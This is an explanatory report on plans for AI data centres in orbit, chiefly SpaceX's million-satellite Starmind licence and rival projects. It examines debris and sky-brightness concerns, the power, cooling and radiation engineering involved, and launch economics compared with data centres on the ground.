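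Amazon, which is building a rival to Starlink, argued that SpaceX had given too little detail about the satellites and their deployment. It also warned of a "wall of satellites" that would obstruct other companies' launches. SpaceX replied that the system would occupy only 0.005% of the volume between 500 and 2,000 km, leaving room for several others of the same size. SpaceX's arithmetic is correct, based on a tube one kilometre wide along each of the layout's 1,544 orbits. Together the tubes fill about 55 million of 1.1 trillion cubic kilometres.

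However, volume is a poor measure of collision risk, because the satellites would travel at about 7.5 km per second and, in the groups at 30 degrees, the 30 orbits at each level all cross one another. Safety at those crossings depends on how reliably the satellites hold their positions and steer around other objects, and a satellite that has stopped responding can do neither.

SpaceX also accused Amazon of contradicting itself by calling the plan both unrealistic and anticompetitive. Both complaints can be true, because a company can complicate its rivals' planning with a licence it never fully uses. SpaceX's better reply is that it seeks no exclusive right to any orbit. Other parts of the exchange had little to do with safety. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, told Amazon to worry about its own network, which he expected to fall about 1,000 satellites short of an approaching deadline. SpaceX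 urged the FCC to cancel Viasat's licences over an older dispute about radio bands.

The strongest evidence on SpaceX's side is its record with Starlink. In March it was operating more than 10,000 satellites and reported only one inactive satellite still in orbit. But Starlink satellites mostly fly below 600 km, where the thin air slows a dead satellite enough to bring it down within a few years. At 1,000 km it could stay up for centuries, so failures would accumulate. A fleet of a million would leave 100 dead satellites there if one in 10,000 failed, or 10,000 if one in 100 failed, which is almost as many as Starlink has in total. Each could be hit by other objects, and the fragments from one collision can cause more collisions, a runaway chain that engineers call Kessler syndrome.

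The FCC approved SpaceX's debris plan only for satellites below 600 km, which will burn up in the atmosphere at the end of their lives. SpaceX wanted the option of moving higher satellites to disposal orbits around the Earth or the Sun when they got old. It supported the request with results from high-speed impact tests, according to the Russian-language report *Орбита не резиновая* (2026). The company said the light, flexible solar panels should break up into very few fragments, and that dense parts such as batteries, electronics and engines posed the greater danger. The FCC found the evidence insufficient and postponed its decision.

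Accounts of the consequences differ. IBTimes UK reports that SpaceX must submit a final debris plan, as a change to its licence, before it deploys anything above 600 km. *Орбита не резиновая* applies the requirement only to satellites that SpaceX does not intend to bring down through the atmosphere. GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) counts four of six proposed altitude bands as affected. The layout from March has no satellites below 686 km, so if IBTimes UK is right, SpaceX cannot yet deploy any of those 998,240 satellites at their planned altitudes.

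SpaceX has promised to check each satellite at a lower altitude before raising it, so that a broken one falls back quickly. It must also report close approaches to the FCC twice a year, according to Head Topics' *FCC Approves SpaceX OneWeb 1M Satellite Constellation With Waiver Delay*, whose headline wrongly includes OneWeb, another satellite network. Both measures help, but neither provides a way to remove a satellite that fails at 1,000 km. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had warned in April that crowded orbits could raise the risk of collisions, including for crewed missions.

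### The night sky and the upper atmosphere

The American Astronomical Society expects Starmind satellites to be bright because they are large. At higher altitudes, they would also stay sunlit, and therefore visible, for more of the night. The satellites would radiate the computers' waste heat as infrared light, adding to the background against which infrared telescopes look for faint objects. Radio telescopes could pick up the satellites' transmissions and stray emissions from their electronics.

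SpaceX says it will aim for a brightness of magnitude 7, the limit astronomical organisations recommend. At that brightness the satellites would be invisible to the naked eye, which can see down to about magnitude 6 under a dark sky (higher magnitudes are fainter), but telescopes would still record their trails. Nobody can yet say whether a satellite more than 70 metres across will meet the target. SpaceX has begun working with NASA, the National Science Foundation and the Vera C. Rubin Observatory on ways to predict and avoid interference from infrared light and laser links.

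The FCC accepted SpaceX's commitment to coordinate with the National Science Foundation as sufficient. The astronomers object that the licence does not formally require this coordination, and that no other licensing agency can act on their concerns. Their objection has merit, because although they credit voluntary cooperation with design changes that made Starlink less harmful, it gives them no remedy if SpaceX later decides that dimmer satellites cost too much.

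The society also raised pollution from launches and re-entries. A satellite that burns up leaves metal particles in the upper atmosphere, where they may damage the ozone layer. If a million satellites lasted five years each, about 200,000 would come down every year. At Musk's target of 10 kg per kilowatt, a 120 kW satellite would weigh 1.2 tonnes:

**200,000 satellites per year × 1.2 tonnes = 240,000 tonnes per year**

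That is several times most estimates of the meteoric material that reaches Earth each year. SpaceX replied that it would study the effects with federal agencies, deploy the satellites in phases and adjust its plans if measurements showed a need. It also argued that the main US law on environmental review does not apply to operations in space, and that other agencies already review launches. Phased deployment would make the effects measurable while the fleet was still small, but it would protect the atmosphere only if SpaceX acted on the results or a regulator forced it to.

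Sending old satellites into orbit around the Sun would avoid re-entry pollution, but it takes propellant and a satellite that still works. A disposal orbit around the Earth takes less propellant to reach but leaves the debris circling the Earth.

### Google's Suncatcher

*Towards a Future Space-Based, Highly Scalable AI Infrastructure System Design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Project Suncatcher. The paper's example is a cluster of 81 satellites at an altitude of 650 km, in a sun-synchronous orbit along the line between day and night. All 81 would fly within a kilometre of the cluster's centre, with neighbours 100 to 200 metres apart.

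They fly so close together because a laser beam spreads as it travels. At twice the distance, a receiver of the same size collects about a quarter of the light, which limits how much data the link can carry. Google wants the whole cluster to work as one large computer, so its chips must exchange data far faster than most satellite links allow. In a laboratory test, one pair of transceivers carried 800 gigabits per second in each direction. Starmind's satellites would be kilometres apart, which is better suited to handling many separate requests, each on a single satellite.

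Google launched a first test satellite on 1 October 2026. It carries four TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs for its own data centres, and solar panels that supply about 1,000 watts, less than a hundredth of the power planned for AI1's payload. On 30 October Google reported the first response from an AI model running on board. The satellite runs one chip at a time, so it can test whether a TPU works in orbit but not whether four can work on a shared task. A single satellite also cannot test formation flying or the fast links between neighbouring satellites, which are the hardest parts of the design. Google plans to launch two satellites in 2027 and connect them by laser.

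### Starcloud and Blue Origin

In November 2025 Starcloud, an American start-up, launched Starcloud-1, a satellite of about 60 kg carrying one NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip. The company used it to run Gemma, a small language model from Google, and to train a tiny model on the works of Shakespeare. The mission tested whether an ordinary AI chip works in orbit. The H100 draws at most about 700 watts, a power level that many satellites already handle.

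In 2024, Starcloud's founders proposed a 5 GW data centre with solar and cooling panels about four kilometres on each side. Early in 2026, the company applied to the FCC for up to 88,000 satellites. According to Tom's Hardware, Starcloud says its second spacecraft, planned for 2027, will be the first to mine Bitcoin in space. Mining is an easy test for an orbital computer because it needs very little communication with the ground.

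Blue Origin, the rocket company owned by Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, filed its own application in March 2026 for Project Sunrise, which would have up to 51,600 satellites in sun-synchronous orbits between 500 and 1,800 km. The satellites would communicate mainly by laser, partly through TeraWave, a network that Blue Origin also plans to build. Earlier that month, Blue Origin had commented on SpaceX's application, asking the FCC to state in the licence that it gave SpaceX no rights to specific orbits. Blue Origin has not flown any hardware for Sunrise.

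### China's constellations and NVIDIA's space hardware

China has launched the largest group of computing satellites. In May 2025 the company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab launched the first 12 satellites of the Three-Body Computing Constellation, which they plan to expand to about 2,800. The satellites exchange data by laser at up to 100 gigabits per second, and they process images and other measurements in orbit instead of sending all the raw data to the ground. The developers put the group's combined speed at 5 × 10^15 operations per second. If these are 8-bit operations, the 12 satellites together match two or three H100 chips, which is tiny for a data centre. The constellation is still ahead of the American projects in number of satellites and in networking.

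In November 2025, a separate group in Beijing announced plans to build a data centre of more than 1 GW at an altitude of 700 to 800 km by 2035. Tom's Hardware reports that China launched a satellite called Supercomputing-1 in September 2026, and that Intel had proposed a two-tier system of data-centre satellites in August.

In March 2026 NVIDIA announced the Space-1 Vera Rubin Module, a version of its newest data-centre hardware for satellites, and named Starcloud among its partners. It claimed up to 25 times the H100's computing performance for inference in space, but gave no delivery date. NVIDIA already sells smaller computers, such as Jetson Orin, for processing data on board satellites. Even with a faster module, power and cooling would limit how much computing each satellite could do.

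The table compares the main projects. Planned sizes are the companies' own announcements or the maximum numbers in their applications.

| Project | Planned size | Planned orbit | Flown so far | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, Starmind | Up to 1,000,000 satellites, about 120 kW each in the first design | 500–1,002 km | Nothing | First satellites as early as 2028; debris plan for altitudes above 600 km |
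| Google, Suncatcher | 81 satellites in the example design | 650 km | One satellite with four TPUs and about 1 kW | Two linked satellites in 2027 |
| Starcloud | Up to 88,000 satellites | 600–850 km | One satellite with one H100 | Second spacecraft in 2027 |
| Blue Origin, Project Sunrise | Up to 51,600 satellites | 500–1,800 km | Nothing | Decision by the FCC |
| ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab, Three-Body | About 2,800 satellites | Low Earth orbit | First 12 satellites, 5 × 10^15 operations per second in total | Further launches |

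## Can satellites power, cool and protect AI chips?

Satellites have already powered and cooled a few AI chips. A Starmind satellite would carry a full rack of 72 chips, which would draw about 250 times as much power as the single H100 on Starcloud-1.

SpaceX has enlarged its first design, AI1, since unveiling it in June 2026, and press reports sometimes mix the versions. The June version had a 120 kW payload, a peak of 150 kW and 110 m² of radiators, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *How Will SpaceX's AI Data Centres Work In Space?* describes a larger version with an average of 175 kW, a peak of 250 kW, a 210 kW solar array and 160 m² of radiators. In October, SpaceX vice-president Michael Nicolls gave an average of 250 kW, according to Naked Science's *SpaceX рассказала, как будут устроены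 ее дата-центры на орбите*. Most of the calculations below use the 175 kW version because it has the most complete published figures.

### Power

Sunlight above the atmosphere carries 1,361 watts per square metre. SpaceX's silicon panels would convert about 18% of it, or 250 W/m². Van Berkel assumes 30%, or about 400 W/m², which requires more expensive cells. Cells also become less efficient as they heat up. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) gives thin silicon an efficiency of about 20% at 25 °C and 15.5% at 85 °C.

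The panels must also supply more power than the chips use. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, sets out a sizing model from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. For one megawatt of IT power, his base case goes as follows:

- Pumps, pointing, communications and other equipment add 25%, for a total of 1.25 MW.
- Power conversion loses 8%, so the panels must supply 1.36 MW.
- An allowance for time out of full sunlight raises that to 1.44 MW.
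- The panels lose 15% of their output over the mission, so they must supply 1.69 MW when new.

**1,690,000 W ÷ 300 W/m² ≈ 5,640 m² of panel per megawatt**

AI1's 210 kW array has less margin. At 250 W/m², it would cover 840 m². After losing 15% of its output, it would supply about 178 kW, which would power the chips but leave almost nothing for pumps and lasers. Musk has since said the arrays will exceed 250 kW, according to the Russian-language report *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт* (2026). With Turyshev's allowances, a 250 kW array could run about 148 kW of chips until the end of the mission, and a satellite would need an array of about 420 kW to average 250 kW for computing, as Nicolls described.

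The choice of orbit determines how much battery the satellite needs. At 550 km, an ordinary orbit takes 95 minutes and can spend up to 36 of them in the Earth's shadow. Turyshev's formula for the battery is:

**battery mass = power × time in shadow ÷ (energy per kilogram × usable share × share left after ageing)**

If the batteries store 200 watt-hours per kilogram and each of the two shares is 80%, the battery would weigh about 6 kg per kilowatt of IT power. But the satellite would pass through Earth's shadow about 5,500 times a year, and deep discharges wear batteries out. If the operator used only 30% of the capacity each time to limit this wear, the battery would weigh about 15 kg per kilowatt. The solar array would also have to be more than 50% larger, because it must recharge the battery while running the chips.

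A dawn-dusk orbit avoids most of this by following the line between day and night. Turyshev counts no battery mass for such an orbit at 600 km, which is slightly optimistic because the Earth's tilt brings an eclipse season around one solstice, with shadows of up to about 20 minutes per orbit by his own geometry. Engadget's *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project* reports that AI1 would be in sunlight 98% of the time. Slowing the chips for the other 2% would lose little computation.

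However, about half the satellites in SpaceX's March layout would orbit at 30 degrees to the equator, where they can spend more than a third of each orbit in Earth's shadow. Mediasat's *SpaceX reveals how its Starmind orbital data centers will look* (2026) says these satellites will adjust to demand and available power. They would therefore do less computing than the others or carry heavier batteries and larger solar arrays.

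### Cooling

On the ground, air and water carry heat away from chips. Space is a vacuum, so a satellite can lose heat only by radiating infrared light, and engineers coat its radiators to emit as much as possible. The astrophysicist Adam Becker said in the Free Press Journal that a vacuum traps heat like a thermos. Both do prevent air and water from carrying heat away, but a thermos also has silvered walls to suppress radiation.

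The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power that a surface emits:

**P = ε × σ × A × T⁴**

A is the radiator's area in square metres, and T is its temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). The constant σ is 5.67 × 10^-8 W/m²K⁴. Emissivity, ε, is the heat the surface emits as a fraction of what a perfect emitter would emit at the same temperature. Heat output rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a radiator that runs 10% hotter in kelvin emits 46% more heat.

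If AI1's 160 m² of radiator panel emits from both sides, it has 320 m² of surface. To shed 175 kW, each square metre must emit 547 W:

**T = (547 ÷ 5.67 × 10^-8)^¼ ≈ 313 K, or 40 °C**

Real surfaces emit less heat than perfect emitters, and they also absorb heat from the Sun, the Earth and the rest of the satellite. Turyshev allows 150 W/m² for this absorbed heat. Gaalema and colleagues estimate the Earth's infrared contribution at about 34 W/m² for a well-shaded panel at 600 km, under nearly ideal conditions. The table gives the radiator temperature in each case, and the last column includes Turyshev's allowance.

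| Heat to shed | Radiator panel, both sides emitting | Perfect emitter | Emissivity 0.9 | Emissivity 0.9, absorbing 150 W/m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kW (June design) | 110 m² | 313 K | 322 K | 342 K |
| 175 kW (later design, average) | 160 m² | 313 K | 322 K | 342 K |
| 210 kW (all the array's power) | 160 m² | 328 K | 337 K | 355 K |
| 250 kW (later design, peak) | 160 m² | 343 K | 352 K | 368 K |
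| 175 kW (mixed versions) | 110 m² | 344 K | 353 K | 369 K |
| 250 kW (mixed versions) | 110 m² | 376 K | 386 K | 398 K |

The last two rows combine the later power figures with the June radiator, as some reports do. This makes cooling look much harder than it does in either published design. The 210 kW row is probably the best guide to steady operation, because the chips, pumps and lasers all produce heat.

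All these temperatures assume that the published areas measure one side of the panels. If the areas already include both sides, both designs' radiators would have to run at about 373 K even with perfect emission. That is close to the 370 K at which Musk says AI chips are designed to operate, so SpaceX may well have counted both sides.

### Why Turyshev's radiators are so much larger

Turyshev's base case needs 2,500 m² of radiator per megawatt, while AI1's 160 m² for 175 kW comes to about 914 m² per megawatt. Most of the gap comes from his margins and from the way he counts area. A perfect emitter at his chosen 350 K sheds 851 W/m², and each further assumption raises the area for one megawatt of IT power:

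| Assumption added | Area per megawatt |
|---|---|
| Perfect emitter at 350 K, one side | 1,175 m² |
| Emissivity of 0.9 | 1,306 m² |
| Partly blocked view of space (85%) | 1,536 m² |
| 25% more power for other equipment | 1,920 m² |
| 150 W/m² of absorbed heat | 2,495 m² |

His formula doesn't account for a panel's second side. If both sides emit equally well, his 2,500 m² of surface needs only 1,250 m² of panel. Running the radiators hotter could make up the remaining difference of about 37%. With all his other margins unchanged, AI1's panels would shed the heat of a 175 kW payload at 372 K (about 99 °C), so the two sets of figures are compatible if the radiators can run that hot.

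That condition is hard to meet because heat flows only from hotter things to colder ones. The radiator must be cooler than the liquid that feeds it, and the liquid cooler than the chips. Van Berkel used a radiator temperature of 370 K in his example, which is too hot if the chips are also at 370 K. He calculated that a Starlink V2 Mini producing 40 kW would need 19 m² of double-sided radiator, but noted that the radiator appears two to three times smaller in photographs. His 40 kW is probably too high, since Google's researchers estimate about 28 kW for the same model.

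Gaalema and colleagues estimate how NVIDIA's Rubin chips, which AI1 would use, respond to warmer coolant. They start from NVIDIA's published figures for coolant at 45 °C and extrapolate:

| Coolant | Clock speed | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|
| 45 °C | 2.38 GHz | 0.213 J |
| 60 °C | 2.05 GHz | 0.274 J |
| 85 °C | 1.35 GHz | 0.322 J |

With coolant at 60 °C (333 K), the chips reach their internal limit of about 105 °C, and any warmer coolant forces them to slow down. Most of the temperatures calculated for AI1 are above 333 K. A radiator emits 61% more heat per square metre at 85 °C than at 45 °C, but each token also produces 51% more heat. The radiator area per token would therefore shrink by only about 6%, before counting absorbed heat, and the solar array would have to grow by half.

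These are extrapolations, and they favour the cool-running design the same paper proposes. SpaceX could also use chips built for higher temperatures. On present evidence, AI1's radiators can shed the heat, but the chips may have to run below full speed much of the time.

### Radiation damage and bit errors

Charged particles harm chips in two ways. Over months and years, they leave trapped charge in the insulating layers, which changes the chip's behaviour until parts of it fail. Engineers measure this cumulative exposure in rads, a unit of absorbed energy. A single particle can also immediately flip a bit or disrupt a calculation, without lasting damage.

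Google's engineers tested both effects on a Trillium TPU and its host server with a proton beam at the University of California, Davis (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025, the Suncatcher paper). They fired protons with an energy of 67 MeV through the chip from below because the main heatsink blocked the way from above. During the exposure, the chip ran memory tests, heavy arithmetic and a language-model workload.

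A chip in the planned orbit would receive an estimated 150 rad a year behind shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminium, or 750 rad over a five-year mission. Memory was most sensitive to cumulative dose and began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, nearly three times the mission total. The other tests ran correctly up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose the engineers tried on a single chip. Cumulative damage therefore looks manageable for a satellite at Suncatcher's altitude.

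Single errors are a bigger concern. The arithmetic circuits and the small memory on the chip were the most sensitive parts. They produced a wrong result without any warning about once every 17 rad, or about nine times per chip per year at 150 rad a year. The main memory produced an error that its correction codes could not repair about once every 44 rad, or three to four times a year, but those errors stop the program, so they don't go unnoticed.

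If NVIDIA's chips behaved like Google's, a 72-chip satellite would make one or two silent errors a day, and a gigawatt of such satellites, with 576,000 chips, would make one every six seconds. These errors are probably acceptable for inference, since a chip handling one request per second would corrupt about one answer in three million. In training, a single wrong number can spread through the shared parameters, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say the effect needs further study.

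Shielding greatly affects the radiation dose. Turyshev gives about 5,000 rad over five years at 600 km behind 3.5 mm of aluminium. At that rate, the memory would reach its 2,000-rad threshold after two years. His figure rises to between 12,000 and 20,000 rad at 1,200 km and a higher inclination. SpaceX's March layout reaches 985 km, so the Suncatcher estimate, made for 650 km, is too low for much of Starmind.

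Thicker shielding need not weigh much if the computer is compact. NVIDIA's new space rack, Kyber Galaxy, takes up a third of the volume of its counterpart on the ground, according to *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026). A 10 mm aluminium shell around a box of that size, about half a cubic metre, would weigh roughly 100 kg, adding about 0.6 kg per kilowatt. But metal cannot stop the most energetic cosmic rays. Google's beam contained only protons, whereas some cosmic rays are heavier nuclei that deposit far more energy in a single strike.

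NVIDIA says Kyber Galaxy tolerates radiation and recovers from single upsets, though Wall reports no error rates. SpaceX wants Terafab, the factory it is developing with Tesla and Intel, to eventually make radiation-hardened chips. Van Berkel rules out hardened chips for AI because existing ones are expensive and several generations behind. A dedicated factory might narrow that gap, but it would first have to make advanced AI chips.

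### Mass per kilowatt

Power, cooling and shielding all add weight, which limits how much computing each rocket can carry. Musk's plan is based on 10 kg per kilowatt, while Turyshev's base case is 34 to 59 kg. The table compares his figures with the most favourable value for each component.

| Component | Turyshev's base case, kg/kW | Most favourable, kg/kW | What the favourable value requires |
|---|---|---|---|
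| Solar panels | 16.9 | 3.4 | 500 W per kg instead of 100 |
| Batteries | 0 | 0 | A dawn-dusk orbit |
| Radiators | 12.5 | 1.9 | Both sides emitting at 370 K, 2 kg/m² instead of 5 |
| Everything else | 5–30 | 5 | The bottom of Turyshev's range |
| Total | 34–59 | 10.3 | |

Musk's figure is therefore just about possible in theory, if every component reaches its best value at once. The solar panels are the furthest from theirs. Turyshev's survey of existing spacecraft found 30 to 165 W/kg, and Gaalema and colleagues put the newest arrays on the International Space Station at about 62 W/kg. Their proposed satellite would raise this to 500 W/kg by mounting very thin cells directly on the radiators. It would be 2.2 km long and deliver 16 MW from 150 tonnes, or 9.4 kg per kilowatt, but it depends on solar cells, chips and radiators that nobody has yet developed. Its radiators would also have to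 run cooler than the 370 K in the table.

"Everything else" covers the structure, propulsion, communications, shielding and the computers' housing and plumbing. For a group of 100 kW satellites, Turyshev uses 20 kg per kilowatt for this category, which brings the total to about 49 kg per kilowatt. The computers alone could exceed Musk's allowance. NVIDIA's GB200 rack weighs about 1.36 tonnes on the ground and draws 120 kW, which is more than 11 kg per kilowatt without solar panels, though a space version can leave out much of the frame and cabling.

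Existing satellites suggest that Turyshev may be somewhat pessimistic. Van Berkel estimates that a Starlink V3 weighs 2,000 kg, including large antennas that AI1 would not need, and generates 100 kW, which works out to 20 kg per kilowatt. But Gaalema and colleagues estimate that the same satellite generates only about 60 kW, or 33 kg per kilowatt. Both estimates use the power from the panels, which is more than would reach a computer running day and night.

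SpaceX's own figures have risen above 10 kg per kilowatt. In June it claimed about 70 kW per ton for AI1, or about 14 kg per kilowatt. Mediasat now reports a mass of up to 4,000 kg. At 4,000 kg, the satellite would weigh 16 kg per kilowatt if it averaged 250 kW and 23 kg if it averaged 175 kW. A million tonnes of satellites a year would then add between 44 and 63 GW, rather than the 100 GW in Musk's plan. At Turyshev's 49 kg per kilowatt, it would add about 20 GW. The extra mass also raises the launch cost per kilowatt.

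### Failure without repair

Technicians routinely replace broken chips in data centres on Earth. In orbit, the simplest solution is to launch spares, as Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest, but this adds mass and cost to every satellite. A dead chip removes only a small part of a satellite's capacity, but a jammed solar array or a coolant leak could disable all of it. Small meteoroids and debris can puncture a radiator, and the expected number of punctures rises with the radiator's area and time in orbit. Large radiators therefore need separate sections and valves, so that one hole does not drain the whole system. SpaceX plans redundant pumping loops and shielding for AI1.

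Turyshev calculates what permanent losses do to a fleet's output. If satellites fail at a constant rate λ per year, the average satellite delivers this much computing over a mission of T years:

**years of computing delivered = (1 − e^(−λT)) ÷ λ**

A five-year mission delivers 3.9 years of computing at a failure rate of 10% a year, and 3.2 years at 20%. To get the full five years of computing, the operator would have to launch 27% more mass at the lower rate or 58% more at the higher one, raising the mass per kilowatt from 49 kg to about 62 or 78 kg. These failure rates are illustrative, because nobody has run a full AI rack in orbit. Starlink's record suggests that SpaceX can keep losses of the satellites themselves well below 10% a year, but it is little help in estimating how long 72 hot, tightly packed chips would last.

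Even a satellite that never fails keeps its original chips, and its panels and radiators can serve only those chips until it comes down. The owner of a data center on the ground can install newer chips and keep using the same power and cooling equipment. If new chips on the ground did 20% more work per watt each year and 10% of satellites failed each year, Turyshev's penalty would rise from 1.27 to 1.93.

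## Would computing in orbit cost less than computing on the ground?

At today's launch prices, computing in orbit would cost far more than computing on the ground. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, which is within Turyshev's range, launching a gigawatt of satellites would cost about as much as building a whole gigawatt site on Earth, not counting the satellites or their chips. Every forecast of a cheaper orbital site depends on launch prices falling by a large factor, and some leave out the cost of making the satellites.

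### What a gigawatt costs on Earth

Van Berkel uses data from Epoch AI and NVIDIA to estimate that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $35–60 billion to build and about $0.9 billion a year to run. The last column of the table lists what an orbital operator would pay for instead.

| Cost on Earth | Van Berkel's estimate | In orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | $12–20 billion | The same chips, in housings built for space |
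| Electrical equipment | $14–18 billion | Solar panels and power converters |
| Cooling | $5–10 billion | Radiators |
| Land and construction | $7–12 billion | Satellite structures and launches |
| Networking | $1–2 billion | Laser links and ground stations |
| Water and other utilities | $0.5–1 billion | Nothing |
| Energy | $0.6 billion a year | Nothing |
| Labour, maintenance, taxes | $0.25–0.4 billion a year | Mission control and replacement satellites |

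The construction rows add up to $39.5–63 billion, a little more than van Berkel's total. His figure for computing hardware looks low, at $21,000–35,000 for each of the site's 576,000 chips, including each chip's share of the servers. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a cost study from a research group that works on the consequences of advanced AI, uses $25.6 billion per gigawatt, or about $44,000 per chip. An orbital site needs the same chips, so it can save less if chips make up more of the total cost.

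Electricity is a small cost compared with construction. A gigawatt used all year is 8.76 terawatt-hours, so $0.6 billion a year implies a price of about $68 per megawatt-hour. Five years of electricity would cost $3 billion, or 5 to 9% of the cost of construction, so the savings from free sunlight alone could not pay for many rockets.

An orbital operator would save more by avoiding the buildings, electrical equipment and cooling plant, but these last much longer than a satellite. Forethought spreads their cost over 20 years and assumes that satellites last five. By the same rule, a five-year comparison should include only a quarter of the $26.5–41 billion that van Berkel gives for everything except chips and networking:

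**(¼ × $26.5–41 billion) + (5 × $0.9 billion) ≈ $11–15 billion per gigawatt**

Forethought's three scenarios for sites on the ground put the costs other than chips at $11–17 billion, so the two sources' figures are nearly the same despite their different chip prices. To match the cost of computing on the ground, an orbital operator would have to pay for satellites, launches, ground stations and spares out of that sum. Interest at 8% a year makes this somewhat easier by raising van Berkel's range to about $14–20 billion, because a building's owner must finance it long before getting most of the use out of it.

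### The launch bill

The cost of launching a gigawatt depends on two numbers:

**launch bill = 1,000,000 kW × mass per kilowatt × price per kilogram**

| Mass per kilowatt | At $100/kg | At $200/kg | At $1,500/kg | At $3,600/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg (Musk's plan) | $1 billion | $2 billion | $15 billion | $36 billion |
| 23 kg (AI1 at 4 tonnes and 175 kW) | $2.3 billion | $4.6 billion | $35 billion | $83 billion |
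| 40 kg (within Turyshev's range) | $4 billion | $8 billion | $60 billion | $144 billion |

The two right-hand columns are both estimates of today's launch price. Forethought uses roughly $1,500/kg, while Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use $3,600/kg for the Falcon 9, the rocket that launches most Starlink satellites. Live in the Future, a technology website, reports that the planned Starlab space station will launch on a single Starship for $90 million. With a full load of 150 tonnes, that would be $600/kg, which is between today's price and the forecasts. But a station is bulky and may weigh much less, which would make the price per kilogram higher.

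Van Berkel is right that a $2 billion launch bill is modest, but that figure assumes both Musk's target for satellite mass and a launch price that nobody yet offers. At $1,500/kg, launching even Musk's lightweight satellites would use up most or all of the $11–17 billion. At $200/kg and 40 kg/kW, launch would cost $8 billion, leaving $3–9 billion to make the satellites and replace the ones that fail.

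The number of launches is a separate problem. With 100 tonnes on each rocket and a working life of five years, a 175 GW fleet of a million AI1 satellites would need:

| Mass per kilowatt | Mass of the fleet | Launches to build it | Launches per day to maintain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | 1.75 million tonnes | 17,500 | 10 |
| 23 kg | 4 million tonnes | 40,000 | 22 |
| 40 kg | 7 million tonnes | 70,000 | 38 |

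The Center for Space Environmentalism also gave the mass of each satellite as four tonnes in a September statement to the FCC, according to KALW's *Google's Project Suncatcher aims to put data centers in space* (2026). If Starship reaches its planned payload of 200 tonnes, all the launch counts halve.

Starship has never flown more than five times in a year, according to Cybernews' *Google AI chips in space face a launch cost test*. The world's rockets carried about 4,900 tonnes to orbit in 2025, and the economist Alessio Terzi thinks they could carry 32,000 tonnes a year by 2040, according to the University of Cambridge's *Space cargo costs set to plummet*. Maintaining a fleet of four million tonnes would require launching 800,000 tonnes a year, 25 times that forecast. The US aviation regulator also currently limits Starship to 145 launches a year, enough for about half a gigawatt of satellites,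 according to Forethought. Regulators can raise the limit, but they would face questions about exhaust. The astronomer Aaron Boley told KALW that putting a tonne in orbit takes 10 to 30 tonnes of fuel, and operators don't pay for the exhaust's effect on the upper atmosphere.

### How far launch prices could fall

Google's forecast of $200/kg by about 2035 rests on a learning curve. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that SpaceX's lowest price per kilogram fell by about 20% each time the total mass it had launched doubled. They start the curve at the introduction of the Falcon Heavy rocket, with a price of $1,800/kg and about 400 tonnes launched. A fall from $1,800 to $200 takes nearly ten doublings:

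**0.8ⁿ = 200 ÷ 1,800, so n ≈ 9.85 and the mass is 400 t × 2^9.85 ≈ 370,000 t**

At 200 tonnes a flight, this is roughly 1,800 Starship flights, or 180 a year for a decade. Launching 104,000 tonnes would lower the price only to $300/kg.

News reports in October 2026 repeated the estimate of 1,800 flights, but they are not independent support for it, because the same estimate appears in Agüera y Arcas and colleagues' preprint. The Vanguard USA (2026) attributes the number to a peer-reviewed analysis published that month, while Clubic's *Data centers dans l'espace* describes an article that Google had only submitted for publication. Clubic also gives the learning rate as 20% a year, but prices on Google's curve fall only if SpaceX launches much more mass, regardless of how many years pass.

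The estimate is very sensitive to the learning rate. Google's researchers got rates from 18% to 24%, depending on the data they used. From the same starting point, a 24% rate would bring the price down to $200/kg after about 100,000 tonnes had been launched, while an 18% rate would require about 860,000 tonnes.

Recent prices also fit the curve badly. SpaceX probably launched most of the 4,900 tonnes that went up in 2025, so its total is now more than ten times the 400 tonnes at which the curve starts. A tenfold increase should have brought the price down to about $860/kg, but Google's own figure for the Falcon 9 is $3,600/kg. SpaceX's costs may still have followed the curve, since Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite estimates that its profit margin is as high as 75%.

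Terzi and Nicoli (2026), in *From Sputnik to starship*, studied more than 4,400 launches and found a similar learning rate, 21.2% per doubling. Yet they expect a price of about $300/kg by 2040, which is higher and later than Google's projection. Much of the disagreement is over how much mass will be launched. Terzi and Nicoli forecast 32,000 tonnes in 2040, while Google's curve requires an average of 37,000 tonnes a year over the decade to 2035. Google's researchers acknowledge that such growth is unlikely without large constellations from companies other than SpaceX, and suggest that orbital AI could supply the demand. If so, someone would have to buy many launches while prices were still too high for orbital computing to be economical.

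A second way to forecast the price is to add up what a flight costs SpaceX. Forethought assumes that a Starship costs $90 million to build, two-thirds of it for the booster, and spreads this over the number of flights:

| Flights per booster / upper stage | Cost per flight | Payload | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | $95 million | 200 t | $475 |
| 10 / 1 | $41 million | 180 t | $228 |
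| 10 / 10 | $14 million | 150 t | $93 |
| 25 / 25 | $7.6 million | 150 t | $51 |
| 100 / 100 | $2.9 million | 150 t | $19 |

Google's researchers made a similar calculation and got about $460/kg without reuse, $60 with ten flights per vehicle and $15 with a hundred. If repairs between flights cost 15% of the vehicle's value rather than 1%, the $15 figure rises to $38.

Ten flights is a modest target for a booster, since a typical Falcon booster is reused about 15 times, according to Forethought. The upper stage is the uncertain part because it returns from orbit at much higher speed and its heat shield must survive without expensive repairs. The catch in November 2026 showed that SpaceX can recover an upper stage, but not how many times it can fly one.

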